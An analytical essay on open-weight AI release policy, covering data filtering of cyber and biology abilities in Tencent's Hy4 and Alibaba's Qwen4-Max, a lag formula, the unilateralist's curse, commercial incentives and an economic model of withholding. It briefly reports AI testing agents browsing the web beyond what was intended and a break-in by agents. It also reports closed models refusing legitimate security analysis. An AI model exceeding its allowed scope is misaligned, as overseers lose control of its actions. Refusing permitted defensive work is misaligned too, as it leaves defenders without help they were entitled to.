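Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reported that the company excluded exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training material but kept material on finding and fixing flaws. Security teams use reverse engineering to understand malicious software, so Tencent seems to have given up some defensive value to make the model less useful to attackers.

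Tencent also wanted to limit help with harmful biology. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that its internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and that the company concluded from tests that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. These conclusions came without scores that outsiders could compare.

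Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety testing. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* expected the download within days, but coverage of the launch confirms only the promise, not publication. With the weights, outside researchers could retrain Hy4 on hacking tasks and measure how quickly the ability came back, which Tencent did not report from its own tests.

### Qwen4-Max, filtered and still closed

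Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. According to Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, the company sorted its training data by the intent of each task, keeping material for detecting and repairing vulnerabilities and removing material for attacks. In a statement quoted by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, Alibaba said its internal experts had found substantially better cyber defence and significantly stronger protection against offensive use. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the company relied on special safety data and training after the main stage. An attacker with the weights could probably undo that later training more easily than the data filtering.

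Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reported that Alibaba also said its internal evaluations had found no evidence that Qwen4-Max could significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. If Alibaba believed that, it had little safety reason to keep the weights private. It kept them private anyway and promised only to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

Revenue is a good explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba said the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It sells access to the model through its cloud and its own applications, and it had kept earlier flagships closed without citing danger. Size may also have mattered, because Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is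 above the draft catalogue's threshold, and selling access through an API would need no licence.

Alibaba may have kept the model closed partly for safety. Its evaluators may have judged the model safe as a hosted service but been less sure about a version that strangers could retrain, in which case the company's statement was true. However, Alibaba had published Qwen3.8-Max, a model of the same total size, three months earlier, and Moonshot published a filtered model that was even larger.

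Filtering training data makes sense even for a closed model, because users can trick a hosted model into answering, and a model that knows less about attacks has less to reveal. If Alibaba trains its smaller Qwen4 models on the same filtered data, the filtering will limit what its published models know too. Whether those models are also weak at attacks will be better evidence of Alibaba's view of open-weight risk than its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

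Outsiders cannot check much of this. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that Alibaba did its own safety evaluations and that nobody had independently verified them. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%). American companies have been vague about filtering as well. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' claims to have filtered their training data and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

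### Whether the companies were anticipating the rules

Ding and Anderson present the cuts in cyber ability as following the government's October proposal and as part of a wider series of official signals, including an early November announcement that China's economic planning agency was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. The order of events supports only part of this account.

Z.ai announced its delay two months before the draft appeared, but it had attended the commerce ministry's talks in July and may have known what officials were thinking. Moonshot announced its filtered model about a week after the draft came out, which is hardly enough time to clean the data, train a model of about three trillion parameters and compare it with an unrestricted version. Moonshot probably decided to filter before the draft was published, though officials could have told companies privately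 what was coming. Tencent and Alibaba had a few more weeks, but they too must have chosen much of their training data before they launched.

The draft also only loosely matches what the companies removed. Alibaba kept vulnerability detection and dropped attack material, much as the draft would license the first and ban some forms of the second, but that is the obvious place for any developer to draw the line. Tencent and Alibaba also both announced biological safeguards, although the draft's AI entries don't cover information about pathogens in models.

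Some of the people involved seem to think the danger is real. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, said in Hong Kong in November that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". In October, Tencent had made the embarrassing disclosure that AI agents it used for testing had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended.

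The most likely explanation is a mixture of these motives, any of which is easy to act on because filtering is cheap. A company that filters can still publish and sell a good coding model, and can show officials and customers that it has taken precautions. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot remove all risk. Because filtering costs so little, commercial pressure is much less likely to stop a company from doing it than from withholding a flagship model.

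### A long lag in one ability and a short one overall

Filtering can make an open-weight model lag further behind closed models in a dangerous ability than in other abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that closed models gain five points a month on a hacking test, and that without filtering the best open-weight developer's model would be four months behind in everything, and so 20 points behind on that test. If filtering lowers its score by another ten points, the model will be six months behind in hacking but still four months behind in mathematics, translation and ordinary programming.

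If filtering takes the same ten points off every later open-weight model, the hacking lag stays at six months. The lag keeps growing only if the filter removes more each time or the ability stops improving altogether. A filter that kept open-weight models' knowledge of pathogens near zero would stop that ability from improving. Closed models would keep improving, so the lag in that subject would grow by a day every day until an attacker restored the knowledge or another developer published an unfiltered model.

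The evidence so far suggests that filtering causes something closer to a fixed delay in cyber and a growing delay in biology. Moonshot's filter removed less than one generation's progress in hacking. In biology, O'Brien and colleagues reduced some scores to chance, but they used small models and a harmless proxy. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology, though Chinese developers have announced more of it for cyber.

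If an open-weight model scores lower on hacking than the leading closed models, that will not be enough to show that filtering caused the gap, because the model may be weaker overall. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 trailed the closed leaders badly in both hacking and mathematics, and nobody would filter out mathematics for safety. Developers could show the filter's effect by publishing scores for the same model with and without it, as Moonshot did, and then again after a serious attempt to retrain both versions.

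## Why one willing releaser is enough

Moonshot can filter its training data and Z.ai can delay releasing its weights, but neither controls what the other publishes. The fifth premise is that enough developers will hold back for the lag to grow. How many must hold back depends on how quickly the others catch up.

### The lag formula

Each developer needs some time to build a model that matches a closed model's dangerous ability (its catch-up time, c), and may then keep the weights private for a while (w). The lag is the smallest sum of the two among all n developers:

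lag = min(c₁ + w₁, c₂ + w₂, …, cₙ + wₙ)

A developer that never publishes has an infinite w and is left out of the calculation. Suppose developers A, B and C catch up after 4, 6 and 9 months.

| What the developers do | Lag |
|---|---|
| All three publish at once | 4 months |
| A waits one month, B and C publish at once | 5 months |
| A withholds for good | 6 months |
| A and B withhold for good | 9 months |
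| Only C withholds for good | 4 months |

A's restraint lengthens the lag by at most two months, however long A withholds its models, because B publishes at month six. C can withhold all its models without changing the lag. If B were as fast as A, A's restraint would not change the lag either.

The formula simplifies by treating catch-up times as fixed. Developers learn from each other's published weights, as Chinese laboratories did from Llama. If A stopped publishing, B might need seven months instead of six, and A's restraint would then add three months of delay.

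The formula also applies to closed developers. OpenAI's catch-up time for its own abilities is zero, so OpenAI decides how long the wait for its open weights is. If every other company had stopped publishing, gpt-oss-120b would still have given people weights about as capable as OpenAI's o1 a little over seven months after o1 came out. A thief who copied a closed model and posted it online would also shorten the lag.

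### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about avoiding harm, one of them could easily release a dangerous model by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if they think it would. A harmful action then happens if even one member is too optimistic, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

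"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed nuclear secrecy was harmful, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, and they make their errors independently, the probability that at least one publishes is

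P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that chance down to 10%, each developer would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time. Current tests of dangerous abilities are nowhere near that reliable when a model is close to the danger threshold.

Equal error rates are a generous assumption. Suppose nine developers err 1% of the time and the tenth errs half the time. The chance of a mistaken release is then 54%, and further improvements by the first nine could lower it only to 50%.

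A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with an auction, where a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate because the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated most. In their model, each of four developers should release only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, that rule cuts the chance of a mistaken release from about 50% to about 9%. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value and is not inevitable in group decisions.

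The correction is hard to apply to model weights. A bidder knows roughly how many rivals are in the room, but a developer rarely knows how many other companies have built a comparable model and decided to withhold it. If no rival has released one, the others may have seen a danger, or they may not have caught up yet. A company that assumes they haven't caught up has no reason to doubt its own judgement.

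The curse also applies only if publication is harmful. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that mavericks acting against their contemporaries' wishes have often done good. People may be more likely to remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. Still, the objection has some force for open weights, since Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was holding back the original, and no disaster followed. A lone releaser may be the only one judging correctly. However, a mistake about a pathogen would do far more harm than excessive caution about a text generator.

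### When developers do not decide independently

The 65% figure holds only if the ten developers judge independently, but real developers share information. If all ten accepted the verdict of one evaluator with a 10% error rate, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. If that evaluator missed a danger, all ten might publish, but the lag would be no shorter than if only one had. Joint testing, such as the British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3, could therefore help a good deal if every developer submits its models and treats a bad result as binding.

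A shared regulator has a similar effect inside one country. If six of the ten developers followed one government's decision, there would be five independent decisions, and the chance would fall to 41%. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national law only moves the curse from developers to countries, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the release. China's draft controls, for instance, would not bind a French company.

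Europe has some coordination but no common evaluator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and to stay below them, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. That makes signatories' decisions more careful, but two companies can still set different levels and so reach different decisions.

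Once one developer releases a dangerous model, every other developer can follow and argue that its own release adds little risk. Before that first release, developers can also copy each other's restraint. Between August and November 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all took some precaution over their models' cyber abilities, and each company's announcement made it easier for the next to do the same.

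Scientists have managed this kind of collective restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues treat it as an example of a group solving the problem by creating a new way to make decisions. The microbiologists were mostly in one country and were not competing to sell the results, so AI companies would find the same restraint harder.

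### The reward for publishing when others do not

The curse assumes that everyone means well. Commercial competition adds a problem, because each developer that withholds a model makes publication more profitable for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fees and customers for the best open-weight models are worth $120 million a year, and that developers that publish equally good models split this evenly. Publishing a dangerous model costs each of them an expected $35 million in lawsuits and lost trust.

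| Developers that publish | Income for each | Gain from publishing, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $30 million | −$5 million |
| 3 | $40 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $25 million |
| 1 | $120 million | $85 million |

Three developers can withhold their models for excellent reasons and leave the fourth with an $85 million incentive to publish. Even a company that isn't reckless could respond to that incentive if its managers were slightly unsure how dangerous the model is.

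*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes openness as a possible response to rivals, which a company may use to cut costs or enter markets where buyers care about price. On that view, a company's openness should change when its rivals' openness does.

Mistral's launch of Large 4 in October 2026 shows the effect, although the developers showing restraint were closed ones. Mistral advertised that its model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task (ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*). The company argued that defenders must often prove a flaw is real, and that closed models' filters block this work. Tighter restrictions on hacking at Anthropic and OpenAI thus made Mistral's model more attractive to security teams. In June, temporary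 US limits on the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models also increased demand for European models outside American export controls, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

There is no equally clear case of one open-weight developer publishing a model because another had withheld one. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 three weeks after Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, but Moonshot was publishing its models anyway.

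A developer that cares about harm can have the opposite incentive. Its release would change almost nothing if four other companies had already published equivalent models, but if none had, it would make the whole difference and the developer would be the obvious one to blame. So when some companies stop releasing, conscientious developers should become more cautious and commercially minded ones more eager. Under the formula, the decision then falls to whichever eager developer catches up first.

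### The cost of staying in the race

Training costs reduce this risk by limiting the number of companies that can publish a near-frontier model. If only three of the ten developers could afford to train one, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to 27%.

Mistral's experience suggests that staying close to the leading developers is hard. It trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres (Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*), while Moonshot reportedly had up to 20,000 Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. Mistral had gone about five months without a major release, and in August it began offering its customers other companies' models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*). In September it raised €3 billion, which it called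 the largest equity round ever by a European technology company.

Tom's Hardware reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview version of Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, below at least five Chinese open-weight models. Mistral is Europe's best-known AI developer, yet Xiaomi, a company known mainly for phones, scored 46 with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model of about the same size. Performance evidently depends on more than money and chips.

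Cost is also a better barrier to matching the frontier than to reaching any fixed level of danger. Keeping up with the frontier gets more expensive, but a given ability tends to get cheaper to reach as methods and chips improve. If a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen costs a billion dollars to train this year, a developer that can't afford it now may be able to in three years. A shrinking pool of developers who can keep up would therefore lengthen the measured lag between open and closed models more reliably than it would keep a particular dangerous ability private.

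### Who would still publish

Suppose Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all stopped publishing strong models. Several other companies could still release something fairly close to the frontier.

| Developer | Open-weight models | What it has said about when it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | No widely reported threshold |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4, with weights from 29 October 2026 | Tests before release, but no widely reported level at which it would withhold |
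| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss, from 2025 | Its "High" level for biology and cybersecurity |
| Nvidia (US) | The Nemotron series | A written framework for assessing frontier risks |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling, from July 2026 | No widely reported threshold |

Meta and Amazon also belong on the list. Meta has written thresholds, but it is uncertain how much they affect what it releases. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models in December.

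Xiaomi would probably shorten the lag most. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the highest general score among the open-weight models in October's comparison and was the cheapest to run of those listed, at $0.13 per index task against $2.00 for Kimi K3. It scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix security flaws, the same as xAI's closed Grok 4.7. But Xiaomi is Chinese, so a government order could stop it from releasing models, along with the other Chinese developers. MiMo has about a trillion parameters, which is below the draft catalogue's size threshold, but a successor could still be covered if it ranked high enough.

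Mistral is the most informative case because it published a model after acknowledging a danger. It offered a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October and released the weights 23 days later. In between, security companies and government bodies tested a version with looser moderation and extended cyber abilities. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral conceded the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

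Those safeguards consist largely of trained refusals. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, the highest rate it knew of for an open-weight model. The tests did not cover retrained copies of the model. Mistral also warned that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that customers host themselves. During the 23 days of testing, three more weeks of reinforcement learning made the published version better at coding and defensive security than the preview, according to iXBT.

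"I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He added that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access", which he regards as protection for users whom a provider might otherwise cut off. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had dismissed American executives' warnings about human extinction as self-serving. So Mistral's leaders saw some risk but gave more weight to independence, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the releaser misjudges the danger.

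Large 4 would leave attackers with less than the best Chinese models offer, but the difference in cyber ability is modest. The preview scored 50 on the Cyber Index, six points below MiMo. It had the highest score of any model, 82%, on the part of the index that involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then fixing it, and much lower scores than MiMo on the other two parts. (The closed leaders' scores on this index understate their ability, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 declined some tasks.)

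OpenAI has the clearest stated limit of the five. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, a November 2025 comparison of company safety policies, lists the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss after finding it below the framework's High capability threshold. If the company keeps to that standard, it can't publish a model as capable in biology as its 2025 ChatGPT Agent without a safeguard that survives retraining. Opinion inside the company also seems unfavourable to more openness at the frontier. Scientific American reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape".

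The same article quotes James Landay, who expects competition from Chinese developers and smaller American laboratories to push the leading companies into releasing more capable open models. If the Chinese developers withdrew, that pressure would ease, but the American companies would have the market for open weights nearly to themselves. Nvidia has a particular reason to supply that market, because companies that run open-weight models need chips.

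More developers have written limits now than a year ago. The 2025 comparison covered eight companies and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Z.ai and DeepSeek have since published theirs. These new frameworks help with the developers who were likely to be first, but the lag would still depend on companies without a clear stopping point, such as Xiaomi and Mistral.

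### Whom a delay hurts

A longer lag delays only people who depend on published weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds an economic model around this point. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for attack and defence. A hypothetical planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses whether to keep the AI model behind a hosted service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost no restrictions.

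The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some have neither the money nor the legal freedom to find a substitute.

With chance added to the lag formula, each route to a substitute has a constant probability of succeeding per unit of time, and a group gets the ability from whichever route works first. If a group has three independent routes that would each take two years on average, the average wait for a substitute is eight months. Closing one of the routes raises the average wait only to a year.

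In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model and defenders take 1.43, so withholding gives these attackers a relative advantage. After one year without publication, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at the start adds more to the defender's expected ability (50 points) than to the attacker's (39 points). Opportunistic attackers gain the most from publication, because they had almost no other way of getting that ability.

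Delaying a model's release hurts defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. But it also keeps dangerous abilities from amateurs, which can be reason enough to withhold the model, depending on how much harm they would do.

Withholding open-weight models could hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, its team wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the evidence never left the company. This is a single incident, and a private copy of a model from a vetted supplier would have worked too. Commey suggests that arrangement for operators of critical infrastructure, and notes that nobody has measured how often refusals block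 legitimate security work.

Commey compared the policies by calculating which was best under each of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how quickly each group finds substitutes and how much harm opportunistic attackers do.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep behind a hosted service | 18.3% |
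| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Hosted access was best in 32.3% of cases when he widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. The results are more useful for showing which conditions favor hosted access. It was best in only 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range where opportunistic misuse was mildest, but in 38.2% in the quarter where misuse was most severe. It was best less often when attackers found substitutes faster.

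The paper also gives a formula for whether early access achieves anything. A selected defender has to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey's baseline assumes that putting protection in place takes about five months on average. Under that baseline, a representative defender has a 14% chance of being ready within Mistral's 23-day delay, a 9% chance within Z.ai's two weeks, and about a 70% chance within a full year. Emergency patches can take much less than five months, so the real chances may be higher, but delays of a few weeks look short for hospitals or power companies.

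The model has important gaps. It excludes shocks that affect everyone at once, such as a leak that gives every group the same AI model on one day, and it leaves the analyst to supply the social cost of a catastrophe. It also assumes that publication has its own benefits, such as privacy and competition, and changing the size of those benefits affects the ranking at least as much as changing attackers' speed does. Two analysts could use the model and reach opposite recommendations if only one of them expects engineered pandemics.

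*The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), a game-theory model, is more favourable to withholding. It finds that public release leads to a race in which attackers and defenders improve together without either getting ahead, while a temporary gap in ability makes society better off. GPT-5.1 estimated the capability figures it uses for real models, so they are no more reliable than Commey's. Commey lists attackers who find substitutes independently as one of his own model's additions. Defenders would otherwise keep their advantage for as long as the developer withholds the model, but such attackers can end it on the day Xiaomi or Mistral publishes an equivalent.
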